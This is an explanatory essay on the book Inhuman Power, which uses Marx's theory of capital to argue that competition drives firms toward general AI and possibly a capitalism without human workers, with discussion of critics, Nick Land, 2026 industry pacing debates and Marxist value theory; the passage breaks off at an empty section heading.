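# Nick Dyer-Witheford on artificial general intelligence, the singularity and capital as an inhuman power

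## The book, its authors and the meaning of "inhuman power"

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff use Karl Marx's theory of capitalism to explain why firms are building artificial intelligence (AI) and where that may lead. They argue that competition pushes owners to replace workers with machines, and so toward AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Capitalism might then continue with humanity as a surplus species, or with no humanity at all. According to the publisher's summary, AI "will render humanity obsolete" or turn people into technologically altered wage-earners, unless a communist revolution intervenes. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues are more guarded in the introduction, where they write that the present phase of AI adoption may last far longer than enthusiasts expect, and that it may "stagnate, stall out and implode".

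Dyer-Witheford taught at the University of Western Ontario in Canada and helped create its Faculty of Information and Media Studies in the late 1990s. He was due to retire in June 2025, according to FIMS News' *Cyber-Marx celebrates 25 years since publication* (2025), and the university now lists him as an adjunct research professor. His best-known earlier books, *Cyber-Marx* (1999) and *Cyber-Proletariat* (2015), draw on autonomist Marxism, a tradition that began in Italy. It starts from workers' own struggles and treats machinery as something managers use against them. Later autonomists hoped workers could turn computers and networks to their own ends. Dyer-Witheford shared that hope, and in DigiLabour's interview *Dyer-Witheford: AI Capitalism* (2019) he said some "auto-critique" was in order. He also cautioned in the interview that he was giving a personal interpretation of a joint work.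 In 2019 Kjøsen was an assistant professor at Western and Steinhoff was a doctoral student in the same faculty. Steinhoff now teaches at University College Dublin.

The book has three chapters between an introduction and a conclusion. The first, "Means of Cognition", presents AI as future infrastructure that firms would rely on as they now rely on electricity. The second, "Automating the Social Factory", covers automation in workplaces and daily life and describes seven kinds of conflict over it. The third, "Perfect Machines, Inhuman Labour", is about general AI, and the conclusion, "Communist AI", discusses what a revolutionary movement should do with such technology. Mario Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020) places the book between two left-wing positions that its authors reject. One minimises AI, stressing the hidden human labour behind supposedly automatic systems. The other, left accelerationism,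 welcomes automation as a way out of capitalism.

A Spanish translation, *Poder inhumano*, appeared in Buenos Aires in 2024. Ramírez Chaves (2026), reviewing it in the Madrid journal *Revista de Filosofía*, called it outstanding and praised its penetrating, even frightening, account of what AI means economically and historically. His doubts concern the last chapter, where the authors call Marx's idea of labour too centred on human beings. He objects that they base this criticism on two works, the 1844 manuscripts and *Capital*, and leave out *The German Ideology* and others. He adds that their comparison of human and animal cognition ignores history and politics, such as the fact that animals do not found states. He also asks how capitalism without people would work if capitalism depends on separating producers from the means of production, and whether one AI would own the factories while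 another worked in them. He grants that the authors address this problem, but their answer does not satisfy him.

### Terms from Marx

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx defines capital as money circulated to make more money. A peasant who sells corn to buy clothes is finished once he has the clothes to use, whereas a merchant who buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 ends with a larger sum of money. Marx writes the merchant's circuit as M–C–M′, money to commodity to more money, where M′ = M + ΔM, and calls the increment ΔM surplus-value. The process has no built-in end, because £110 is as limited a sum as £100 was and there is the same reason to increase it.

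Marx traces the increment to labour-power, the capacity to work, which a worker sells for a wage. The worker adds more value to the product than the wage is worth, and the employer keeps the difference. In Marx's chapter *Conversion of Surplus-Value into Capital*, a spinning-mill owner advances £8,000 for cotton, machinery and the like and £2,000 for wages. The £8,000 is constant capital, whose value passes into the yarn without growing. The £2,000 is variable capital, the only part that yields new value. If the spinners add £4,000 of value in a year, £2,000 replaces their wages, £2,000 is surplus-value, and the yarn is worth £12,000.

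Fixed capital is the durable part of constant capital, such as the mill and its machines, whose value passes into the product over many years. The organic composition of capital is the ratio of constant to variable capital, here 4 to 1. If the owner buys more machines and dismisses half the spinners, so that constant capital is £9,000 and variable capital £1,000, the ratio rises to 9 to 1.

In this scheme, AI is fixed capital. In a passage that Ramírez Chaves quotes, the authors say its social function is to reduce necessary labour, the part of the working day that covers wages, and so increase surplus-value. On Marx's premises, even very clever software adds no new value. Most economists outside the Marxist tradition reject those premises, and in the third chapter the authors challenge them from within Marxist theory by asking whether a sufficiently general machine would count as a worker.

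### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, an online summary of the book, the authors define AI as the ability of software to make reasonable generalisations from limited data in a limited time. Software is more intelligent the wider the field in which it can do this and the less information it needs. Robots differ from AI because they have bodies and sensors, while AI is software that needs hardware to run on.

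Narrow AI works in one domain, such as ranking search results or screening loan applications. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could apply what it learns in one domain to another. Artificial superintelligence would go far beyond human ability, and the authors consider it even more speculative. In 2019 they saw only narrow AI in use, though their introduction names several firms then pursuing AGI, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Sanctuary, a small Vancouver company. Sanctuary's owner, Geordie Rose, spoke of "fundamentally altering the basis of capitalism itself". The same year, Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that general AI and superintelligence remained largely science fiction.

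Khreiche notes that the authors prefer the term AGI to "human-level machine intelligence", which carries assumptions about what is essentially human. The choice is relevant to the word "inhuman" in the title, because a machine could have general abilities without thinking as people do.

### The passage from 1844

The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects a technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, around 2045. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues note that this would be 201 years after the young Marx wrote that "finally an inhuman power rules over everything". Their book takes its title from that line, though they say Marx was not writing about robots.

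The line comes from a discussion of needs and money in Marx's *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*. Marx writes that under private property, each person tries to create new needs in others to get their money, until money becomes the only need the economy really produces. He describes a poor man living in a cellar that is never his own home because the landlord can evict him if he fails to pay. Marx then argues more generally that a person's means of life belong to someone else, that everything, including the person's own activity, is something other than itself, and that an inhuman power rules over it all. In the same sentence, he adds in parentheses that "this applies also to the capitalist".

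So Marx does say that this power rules the capitalist too. The introduction to *Inhuman Power* quotes the line without the parenthesis and explains it through the dispossession of workers; Ramírez Chaves restores the parenthesis in a footnote. The omission is a little odd, because the parenthesis is the best support in the manuscripts for the idea of a power that belongs to nobody. Marx's next paragraphs suggest that an owner can be subject to this power without noticing it. The idle rich, he writes, see wealth only as their own power and have not yet felt it as an alien one, while sober industrialists understand wealth better and gradually push them out.

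What Marx means by alienation, or estrangement, he sets out in another part of the manuscripts, "Estranged Labour". It has four aspects:

- Workers lose the product, which belongs to another and confronts them as a hostile force.
- They lose their own activity, since work is something they do under compulsion and shun as soon as the compulsion stops.
- They lose what Marx calls species-being, the free and conscious making of things that distinguishes human life, because work shrinks to a means of staying alive.
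- They become estranged from other people.

Marx then asks to whom the alien product belongs. He rules out gods and nature and concludes that "only man himself can be this alien power over man", which fits awkwardly with the book's title. In this passage the power has an owner, the capitalist. A few pages later Marx says of the capitalist that what is an activity of estrangement in the worker is a state of estrangement in the non-worker. He promises to look more closely, but the manuscript breaks off. The 1844 text therefore supports two views of the capitalist, as master and as fellow subject, and Marx did not reconcile them there. In both views, the inhuman power is a condition that people have made among themselves, not a thing with a mind.

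### From "alien power" to "autonomous capital"

The introduction connects the 1844 line to a passage in *Capital*, written more than twenty years later. Workers spend their wages on living and must come back for more, while the employer keeps what they have made and uses it to hire them again. The worker thus constantly produces wealth in the form of capital, which Marx calls "an alien power that dominates and exploits him". Dyer-Witheford and colleagues write that "AI, we posit, is alien power", by which they mean "the power of autonomous capital". They regard AI as the culmination of alienation, when the market system takes on a life of its own. Marx saw the alien power as capital as a whole, with machines as one of its forms, whereas Dyer-Witheford and colleagues single out AI as the form in which capital as a whole might become self-sufficient.

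The word "autonomous" goes back to another of Marx's phrases. In the M–C–M′ movement, value alternates between money and goods, persisting and growing through these changes. Marx writes that value turns into an *automatisches Subjekt*, an "automatic subject", which the older English translation renders as "an automatically active character". "Subject" here means whatever stays the same through the changes and drives them. Marx reverses the ordinary account of business, in which a person is the subject and money the tool, and describes the owner as "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". The consciousness and will belong to the owner, but the aim of endless increase comes from the movement of capital.

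The title can refer to inhuman machines, meaning intelligences that are not human, or to inhuman capital, meaning a social process indifferent to the people caught up in it. Either can exist without the other, since a public laboratory in a socialist country might build such machines, and Marx already saw capital as inhuman in the age of steam. The book connects the two through capital's dependence on human beings. Capital has so far needed people to do the work, and the first chapter considers what would happen if "dead labour", Marx's name for past work stored up in machines, acquired the powers of perception and thought that only living workers have had. *Inhuman Power* describes the aim of AI development in that chapter as a level of automation "giving capital unprecedented independence from labour". Writing alone, Dyer-Witheford warned those who hope AI will free humans from capital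 that it may instead allow capital to do without them.

Khreiche also finds in the title a hint that AI's course is unknowable, and connects it to the writer Nick Land, whose 2014 essay "The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence" treats the two as identical. *Inhuman Power* presents that prospect as a reason to oppose capitalist AI.

### Whether capital can rule anyone

An obvious objection is that capital wants nothing. Directors approve budgets, engineers write code and ministers sign contracts, and talk of capital's power excuses them from responsibility. Marx gives this objection some support in his 1844 remark that only man can be the alien power. In *Capital*, he also writes that the capitalist alone decides how to divide surplus-value between personal spending and new investment: "It is his deliberate act."

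The Marxist reply begins in the next paragraph of the same chapter. Competition makes each owner feel the laws of capitalist production "as external coercive laws". A mill owner who spends the year's profit on a country house will be undersold by a rival who spent his on better machines. The first owner must then buy better machines too or lose the mill, and it makes little difference whether he is generous, greedy or privately dislikes machines. Marx says the miser's passion for wealth is a quirk of character, whereas the capitalist's is the effect of a social mechanism "of which he is but one of the wheels". *Inhuman Power* extends the point to the AI industry, whose firms, despite their advanced science, are likewise compelled to make profits, attract investment and defeat rivals.

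This is a good answer to the complaint about will. A process can have a direction that none of its participants chose, and replacing a ruthless owner with a scrupulous one may not change that direction. "Capital rules" is then shorthand for a pattern of pressure, and the people under that pressure still act and can be held responsible for what they do.

Competitive pressure may not bear equally on every firm. Marx allowed that a rich capitalist "ceases to be the mere incarnation of capital" and begins to enjoy his money. The book describes an AI industry dominated by a few very large companies with generous state support, which can presumably make choices that a struggling mill owner could not. But these companies can also be fierce rivals. The same chapter reports firms stripping university departments of professors and of students who had not yet finished their degrees. The reply also doesn't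 show that people acting together are powerless, since a law can bind all owners at once, while competition constrains each one separately. The book's call for a revolution depends on people having this collective power, and Dyer-Witheford contrasts "genuine social deliberation" about AI with submission to "competitive automatism".

The word "autonomous" also has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the course of capital is independent of what any single owner wants, and competition can bring this about. The stronger sense is that capital could do without owners, workers and customers altogether. Competition cannot bring this about by itself, because its coercive laws operate only where there are people to coerce, so the argument has to rely on what the machines could do.

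## Why competition is said to lead toward general AI and a singularity

Dyer-Witheford and colleagues trace the prospect of general AI to each firm's effort to produce more cheaply than its rivals. In their account, when one firm automates to cut its costs, the others have to follow. AI extends automation from physical work to perception and reasoning, and then becomes infrastructure that every firm needs. The process would end in a general system able to replace any worker. The early steps of this argument are familiar economics, but the later ones depend increasingly on what engineers will be able to build.

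### One firm's incentive

Suppose several firms sell the same product for 10 and each unit costs 8 to make, leaving a profit of 2 per unit. One firm replaces some of its workers with machines, which cuts its unit cost to 6. If it still charges 10, its profit per unit doubles to 4. It can also cut its price to 9 to win customers and still earn 3, while rivals who match the price earn 1. Eventually the rivals buy the same machines and the price falls further, perhaps to 8.

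| Situation | Price | Profit per unit with the machines | Profit per unit without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 | – | 2 |
| One firm automates | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| That firm cuts its price | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Most rivals have copied it | 8 | 2 | 0 |

By then the firms that automated earn 2 per unit, as they did at the start, and a firm that kept the old method earns nothing. The extra profit has gone but the machines remain, and the next firm to find a cheaper method starts the process again. According to e-flux's *The Automation of General Intelligence*, Marx held that the social relations of production, meaning the division of labour within the wage system, drive the development of machinery. On this view, a new machine spreads because employers have a reason to buy it.

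The arithmetic gives a firm a reason to cut costs, but automation is only one way to do that. The firm in the example could also have got from 8 to 6 by moving to a country with lower wages. In Khreiche's summary, the book describes firms doing both in the late twentieth century, automating factories and offices and moving production abroad. The AI industry still hires low-paid online workers through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Cheap labour can therefore hold automation back, perhaps for a long time. The book counters that the people who prepare data for AI are helping to build their own replacements, and that highly paid data scientists may be doing the same.

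### AI as the means of cognition

In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx describes a factory where the machine has taken over the worker's skill and strength, and the remaining worker only watches over it and guards against interruptions. Sam Popowich discusses this passage in a special issue of the Marxist journal New Proposals (2021). Watching the machine still requires sight and judgement, but machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data without explicit instructions for each case, begins to automate those too.

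In 2016 Andrew Ng, who had led Google's AI research group Google Brain, called AI "the new electricity". Dyer-Witheford and colleagues connect this comparison to what Marx called the general conditions of production, the technologies and institutions that all firms in a given period take for granted. Marx's examples included the means of communication and transport, and they add "means of cognition" for AI that every firm takes for granted. A general condition can still be sold for profit. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that railway tycoons made millions from one of the general conditions of the nineteenth century, and that Google, Amazon and a few others hoped to sell AI that businesses would need every day.

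If that happened, AI would no longer give the firms in the example an edge, but a firm without it would have to close, as a manufacturer without electricity would today. Managers would no longer weigh whether to adopt AI, and much of the profit might go to its suppliers. According to Dyer-Witheford and colleagues, two features of the industry favour this outcome. Governments subsidise AI for economic, administrative and military purposes, and companies give away many software tools, which draws outside programmers to their platforms. Khreiche cites Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as an example of a large firm seeking control over such resources.

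Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors presented all this as a possibility. They cited a 2017 survey of people at an AI conference, which found that adoption remained low and that most successes came from the largest technology companies. Estimates of the industry's size varied too widely to be of much use. One put its revenue at $126 billion in 2015, while another put worldwide spending on AI at only $19.1 billion in 2018.

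### Minimisers, maximisers and the "abyssal" view

The book rejects two left-wing positions on AI. One minimises AI, and the book's example is Astra Taylor's essay "The Automation Charade" (2018). On this view, someone still has to clean the data, monitor the software and keep it running. The book agrees that employers use talk of automation to intimidate workers, but argues that Taylor's position understates what the technology can do. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that the sceptics were largely right "for the moment" but might still be wrong about the long run. That seems fair, since the number of people needed to run a system now gives little indication of how many its successor will need.

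The maximisers are the left accelerationists. Khreiche lists Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams's *Inventing the Future*, Paul Mason's *Postcapitalism* and Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, all of which hold that society can separate modern technology from capitalism and put it to better use. In their introduction to the *New Proposals* issue, Steinhoff and Kjøsen object that these writers have adopted the dream of full automation but dropped the conflict between capital and labour, which leaves it unclear how capitalism is supposed to end.

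Khreiche calls the alternative in *Inhuman Power* an "abyssal view", because Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors hold that nobody can know where AI is going and that its possible uses should "instil political vertigo". According to the reviewer Ozancan Bozkurt, they argue that technology does not lead directly to social change of any kind, and that class struggle and competition between capitalists shape the result. A weakness of the abyssal view is that almost any outcome is compatible with it. Dyer-Witheford was more definite in the interview, where he expected any job losses to come as a "slow tsunami" entangled with ordinary booms and slumps. He contrasted this with the sudden crisis that many computer scientists predicted and with the mainstream economists' view that new jobs always make up for lost ones.

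The book also corrects the "upbeat" view of computers and networks that Dyer-Witheford once shared with other autonomists. He changed his mind, he said, because Google, Amazon and Facebook had consolidated their position since the 1990s and taken control of the data on which machine learning depends. This change affects the reading of Marx's phrase "general intellect", the social knowledge that goes into production. Later autonomists applied the phrase to the abilities of networked people, but the book returns it to the machines that capital has accumulated.

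He has not entirely given up the older hope. In *Cybernetic Circulation Complex*, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni (2026) suggest that if competition between firms has made the designs of generative AI freely available, protest movements may be able to use them, as they did earlier networks. They add that fascist movements are well placed to do the same.

### Kurzweil and the "capitalist directed 'singularity'"

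Dyer-Witheford and colleagues pair Kurzweil's 2045 with Marx's 1844, but the pairing is a rhetorical device and gives no independent reason to expect a singularity in 2045. They are more informative about who funds the prediction. Google's owners, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, were Kurzweil's patrons and employed him as a director of engineering. In 2014 Google also paid $650 million for DeepMind, then a company of 50 people. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues thought that Google's money, expertise and "ideological commitment" made it exceptional in commercial AI research.

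According to Khreiche, the third chapter counts 45 AGI projects worldwide, a small share of the industry. They include DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft's Maluuba, Uber AI and the Human Brain Project. Steinhoff and Kjøsen later pointed out that Kurzweil expects the singularity to transform every aspect of life, and even death, yet still expects there to be "business models".

This is the background to Dyer-Witheford's phrase "capitalist directed 'singularity'" in the DigiLabour interview. He said that it aims, in the name of efficiency and productivity, at "a successor-species rendering humankind obsolete". "Directed" is a slightly awkward word for a process that he elsewhere calls automatic. It may mean that investors fund whatever research promises a profit, and that these market decisions set the direction of research without anyone choosing where it leads. The word could also apply literally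 to Brin and Page, because the authors describe them as fervent advocates of AI.

His warning that capital may become "free from the human" concerns power as well as jobs. At present employers need workers, who can therefore strike. If machines could do every job, people would be free from wage labour but would also have lost their main means of pressure on those who own the machines. Dyer-Witheford feared an "entirely disempowered proletariat" that still had to buy what it needed. (Whether profit itself could survive without human labour is a separate problem in Marx's theory.)

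A singularity requires accelerating change as well as machines as capable as people. *Acceleration and catastrophe* describes the mechanism on which both Kurzweil and Nick Land rely, a feedback loop in which each innovation makes the resources for the next one cheaper to use. Something like this has now begun inside the AI companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The competitive argument fits this case well. AI researchers were expensive labour, with DeepMind's staff costing an average of $345,000 each in 2016, and a company that automates their work also gains speed over its rivals.

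### Nick Land's version

Land, an English philosopher who worked at Warwick University in the 1990s, forecasts much the same future that Dyer-Witheford warns of, but welcomes it. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona quotes Land's 1994 sentence, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Popowich quotes *Inhuman Power*'s description of Land's view, that the union of capital and AI leads "to capital's emancipation from the human".

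The authors therefore disagree with Land only partly about the facts. They also think that what happens to human beings matters, while Land sees no reason to hold the process back for people's sake. Left accelerationists share the authors' confidence in collective action but, unlike them, want to take over the machinery and develop it further. Popowich argues that Marx's pages on machinery allow for people being freed from capital, but also for capital no longer needing people.

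### Whether cheaper labour requires general AI

A company that wants to sort parcels more cheaply has no use for software that can also draft contracts. Taken separately, then, most firms' efforts to cut labour costs lead to many narrow systems. The incentive to build a general one comes from the suppliers. Suppose *N* tasks each need a separate system costing *c*, while a general system costs *G* to build and *a* to adapt to each task. The general system is cheaper when *G* is less than *N* × (*c* − *a*). If a separate system costs $1 million and an adaptation costs $100,000, a firm with five tasks saves money with a general system only if it costs less than $4.5 million to build. For a supplier whose customers have 1,000 tasks between them, the limit is $900 million. The book's account of AI as infrastructure sold by a few very large companies therefore helps explain why competition would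 lead toward general AI, which cost-cutting alone does not explain.

However, an incentive to build general AI does not make it possible. In the 1980s, companies sold expert systems, programs in which specialists had written down the rules of one field. These took a lot of labour to build and update, so developers had a strong incentive to build a version that worked in any field, but their attempts failed.

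The early AGI projects also had motives besides cutting wages. OpenAI was a non-profit when Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors wrote, and Google did not have to automate to survive. Rich companies whose owners believed in the project could afford a long gamble. It seems more accurate to say that conviction, spare money and rivalry between states started the pursuit of general AI, and that commercial competition then made it hard to abandon.

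The authors themselves thought AI-capitalism might stall, and Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni raise the same possibility for generative AI, which in one of their scenarios "will simply not work out". They mention chatbots that invent answers, a sharp fall in technology shares in August 2024, and "model collapse", in which systems degenerate after training only on the output of other systems. Lohmann (2026), in *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology*, goes further and dismisses as propaganda the claim that "scaling", or training ever larger models, might lead to AGI.

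Later progress has undermined the technical part of this scepticism. The authors surveyed an industry of narrow tools in 2019, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes AI as surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". That progress does not prove that one system will soon do every job, and a financial crash could still slow development even if the technology performs well.

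### Whether competition leaves firms a choice

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was something like a test of the claim about compulsion. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the company wanted better security and alignment for the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news.

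So a leading firm can slow down, at least for a while, but this may do little to slow the whole field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of such a slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

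That figure does not isolate the pressure from rivals, and the effect was small partly because Anthropic paused only one training run and continued its other research. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both are shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped in September to gain.

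The requests of people inside the industry are better evidence of compulsion. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", though he believes that a careful company can lead others to improve by its example. Admitting outside evaluators is the only one of the three steps in his September plan that Anthropic could take alone. Common limits on the pace of progress need agreement among companies and then among governments. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in an open letter to support an international effort to the same end, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discuss in *How to pace the US frontier*. When Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI joined the call for guardrails, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

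Marx describes a similar request in *Capital*. In 1863, 26 pottery firms, including Wedgwood, petitioned for state intervention because competition prevented them from limiting children's working hours on their own. Manufacturers who ask for a law that binds their rivals are making a choice, but they are also admitting how little each can do alone.

Amodei acknowledges a further complication in Anthropic's position, which is that a company influences others most when it is ahead, but staying ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example leads other companies both to copy its safety practices and to race it to superintelligence.

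## Whether capitalism could run without human workers

In Marx's theory, profit comes from surplus-value, which only workers produce. If competition does end in machines that can do every job, a company without workers should therefore make no profit. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues accept much of this theory but still think capitalism might outlast its human workforce. Their third chapter tries to reconcile these positions by asking whether a machine could become a worker.

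### Why full automation should end profit

Let *c* stand for constant capital, *v* for variable capital and *s* for surplus-value. The rate of profit is *s*/(*c* + *v*), the surplus divided by everything the owner has spent. For simplicity, suppose that workers always produce a surplus equal to their wages. An owner who spends 80 on machines and materials and 20 on wages gets a surplus of 20 on an outlay of 100, a profit rate of 20%. If automation changes the split to 95 and 5, the surplus is 5 and the rate is 5%. If wages fall to zero, the surplus and the rate also fall to zero.

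The owner could try to get more out of the remaining workers, but the possible gain is limited. In the first case, wages of 20 bought labour that added 40 in new value, half of which covered the wages. At the same pay and hours, wages of 5 buy labour that adds only 10. Even if these workers worked for nothing, the surplus would be at most 10, and the profit rate would be 10/95, or about 10.5%.

In the *Grundrisse*, Marx connects the falling rate of profit with the growth of machinery relative to living labour. He calls fixed capital there "objectified labour endowed with apparent life". The life is only apparent because, in his theory, machines add no new value.

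No single owner has a reason to stop automating. The economist Branko Milanović, in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, points out that automation raises profits for each capitalist who introduces it but lowers the rate of profit for all of them once everyone has done so. The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel called full automation "the absolute inner limit" of capitalism and expected capital to resist automation before it reached that point. Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Mandel but thinks competition would overcome this resistance.

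### Bees, architects and AlphaGo

Marx excludes machines partly because he reserves labour for human beings. In a passage of *Capital* quoted in Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* (2024), he says that a bee's honeycomb would put many architects to shame, but that even the worst architect "builds the cell in his mind before he constructs it in wax". In 1844 he had written that animals make only what they or their young need, whereas people produce "universally". An ox that pulls a plough therefore counts as fixed capital, like the plough.

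*Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* replies that animals' thinking is closer to human thinking than Marx believed, and cites the philosopher Timothy Morton, who accuses Marx of metaphysics on this point. It also discusses AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Some of AlphaGo's moves astonished expert players, most famously the 37th move of the second game. The paper argues that if a person had played like this, everyone would have called it intuitive and creative. Khreiche adds AlphaStar, a later DeepMind program that did well at StarCraft II, a game in which players cannot see everything their opponent is doing.

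These examples weaken the claim that only people are inventive. But Go has fixed rules and one way to win, and AlphaGo never had to decide what was worth doing. The authors also concede that a system performing a strictly defined task is not labouring, however creative it is. That leaves universality as the mark of labour, and a general AI could have that too, because it could take on jobs nobody had programmed it to do.

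A defender of Marx might answer that the architect's plan is conscious. The authors leave open whether intelligence needs consciousness. Consciousness may not matter much to the question of profit, because an employer sells the building and not the architect's experience of designing it. Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, makes the same point about Marx's bee, arguing that a beehive is a beehive whatever process in its maker produced it.

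### Why a labouring machine would still need a wage

Even if general AI could labour, it would not necessarily create value. In Marx's theory labour creates surplus-value only under a particular social arrangement. Slaves may work as hard and as skilfully as wage workers, but the slaveholder owns them as he owns his mules, and on Ross's reading of Marx they produce no surplus-value. A company that bought a general AI would likewise own it as fixed capital. The AI would make the company's products cheaper without adding new value to them.

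To count as variable capital, an AI would have to be what Marx calls "doubly free". It would have to be free to sell its labour-power as a legal person, and "free" of any other way to support itself. As *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* explains the argument, the AI would need electricity and computing power, and if it had to buy them, it could be forced to work for a wage. It would also have to keep updating its software to compete for jobs with people and other AIs.

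Suppose the owner in the example has dismissed everyone, spends the whole 100 on machines and materials, and makes no profit. The machines then become legally independent, and the owner hires them for wages of 20, which the machines spend on power and computing. If they produce a surplus equal to their wages, as the human workers did, the profit rate returns to 20%.

| Situation | *c* | *v* | *s* | Profit rate |
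|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some automation | 80 | 20, paid to people | 20 | 20% |
| More automation | 95 | 5, paid to people | 5 | 5% |
| Full automation, machines owned | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Full automation, machines hired | 80 | 20, paid to machines | 20 | 20% |

The factories in the last two rows could use the same machines and electricity to make the same goods, and differ only in the machines' legal position. Many Marxists would accept this, since they regard value as a social relation, not a physical property of goods. A critic might conclude that value in this sense has little to do with the money an owner makes.

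Kjøsen had worked on the problem before the book. Steinhoff and Kjøsen (2021), in *Marxist Transhumanism or Transhumanist Marxism?*, trace it to his 2013 paper "Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?", which applied Marx's theory of value to a future with androids. In 2018 he published a German article under the same title. Socialist Studies, a British socialist website, approvingly cites the 2013 paper for classing even sophisticated robots as dead labour. The book keeps that classification for machines that somebody owns and discusses what would happen if nobody owned them.

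### The perfect machine

The "perfect machines" of the chapter's title go back to the *Grundrisse*, where Marx imagines machinery as a perpetual motion machine. A machine that costs 1,000 and makes 10,000 items before it wears out adds 0.1 to the value of each. If it made a million items, it would add 0.001. A machine that never wore out would add practically nothing, and its owner could use it as cheaply as the wind. The chapter's modern version is a self-reproducing automaton of the kind described by the mathematician John von Neumann, which gathers raw materials from its surroundings and copies itself.

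While people still work for wages, such a machine greatly helps capital by making food, clothes and housing cheaper. Workers then need less of the day to earn their keep, and the employer gets more of it. Once nobody works for wages, there is no working day to divide between worker and employer. Ross gives the example of a robot that spends 4 hours of a 10-hour day on its own upkeep and reproduction and the other 6 making a widget. Since the robot costs nothing to produce, competition drives the price of the widget to zero, and the owner makes no profit despite having plenty of widgets.

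Marx also mentions machines so improved that they would no longer be machines. The authors read this as leaving room for general AI, which would stop being fixed capital and become living labour. This passing remark is thin support for their reading, since Marx was hardly predicting artificial workers, but it does show that his category of "machine" had limits and that he could imagine an invention outside them.

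### Obsolete people and altered workers

In one of the two outcomes the authors describe for people, general AI takes over the work and humanity permanently becomes a surplus population. Khreiche quotes their description of humanity "as outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital". "Inverted" refers to Marx's idea of a society in which products rule their producers.

In the other, people alter their bodies and minds to stay employable. This is a capitalist version of transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. The publisher's description of the book by Dyer-Witheford and colleagues describes a possible future in which transhumans are "working for a wage until the heat death of the universe". In the journal issue that Steinhoff and Kjøsen edited, Popowich quotes the book's explanation of how this might happen: "no-longer-human beings would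 make obsolete those who decline transformation". Much like Marx's mill owners, workers would have to keep up with their competitors. If some applicants had implants that made them faster, the others would have to get implants too or lose the job.

The technology for altering workers is much less advanced than AI. Steinhoff and Kjøsen's example is Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, which had shown a monkey playing the video game Pong through a connection to its motor cortex. Altered workers might also be only a temporary solution, because employers would replace them too if general AI became cheaper. The authors do not oppose every kind of transhumanism. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that some of his co-authors were interested in a socialist version, while he leaned towards relying less on AI.

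### Two Marxist objections

The title of Wright's article is more absolute than its conclusion. He imagines a taxi driver hidden in a box. The company replaces the driver with a robot that drives in exactly the same way and costs as much as the driver's wages. Fares and profits stay the same, so the robot seems to produce as much surplus as the driver did. Wright answers that the thought experiment ends too soon. In his example, people start ordering restaurant meals at home. Lyft's human drivers notice and begin delivering food, while Uber's robots keep carrying passengers, and Lyft's profits rise above Uber's.

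Wright concludes that people create value because they have "universal causal powers", meaning they can find ways to work harder or smarter in any kind of production. He thinks these powers could be engineered. Future machines might have them for a while and form "hybrid capital", producing surplus-value until they became obsolete. In the long run he expects the distinction between human and machine labour to dissolve. His view of what machines might do is close to the book's, but he does not also require that they earn a wage.

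Ross replies that Marx never derives value from creativity. Einstein worked out special relativity in his spare time while employed at a patent office. The theory transformed industry, but only his office work counted as a source of profit in Marx's sense. Ross's own explanation is that machines are commodities. If a robot earns more than it costs, investors build more robots until the price of its output falls to the robot's cost. A company with a monopoly on the robot can keep an extra profit, but only by taking it from competitors.

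Ross is closer to Marx's text, and his argument supports the book more than he intends. If machines create no value because capitalists buy and sell them, an AI that owned itself and sold only its labour-power might create value. His argument from competition is weaker because it assumes that anyone can keep building robots at the same cost, which may not be true when chips, electricity or land are scarce.

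### How general AI has become

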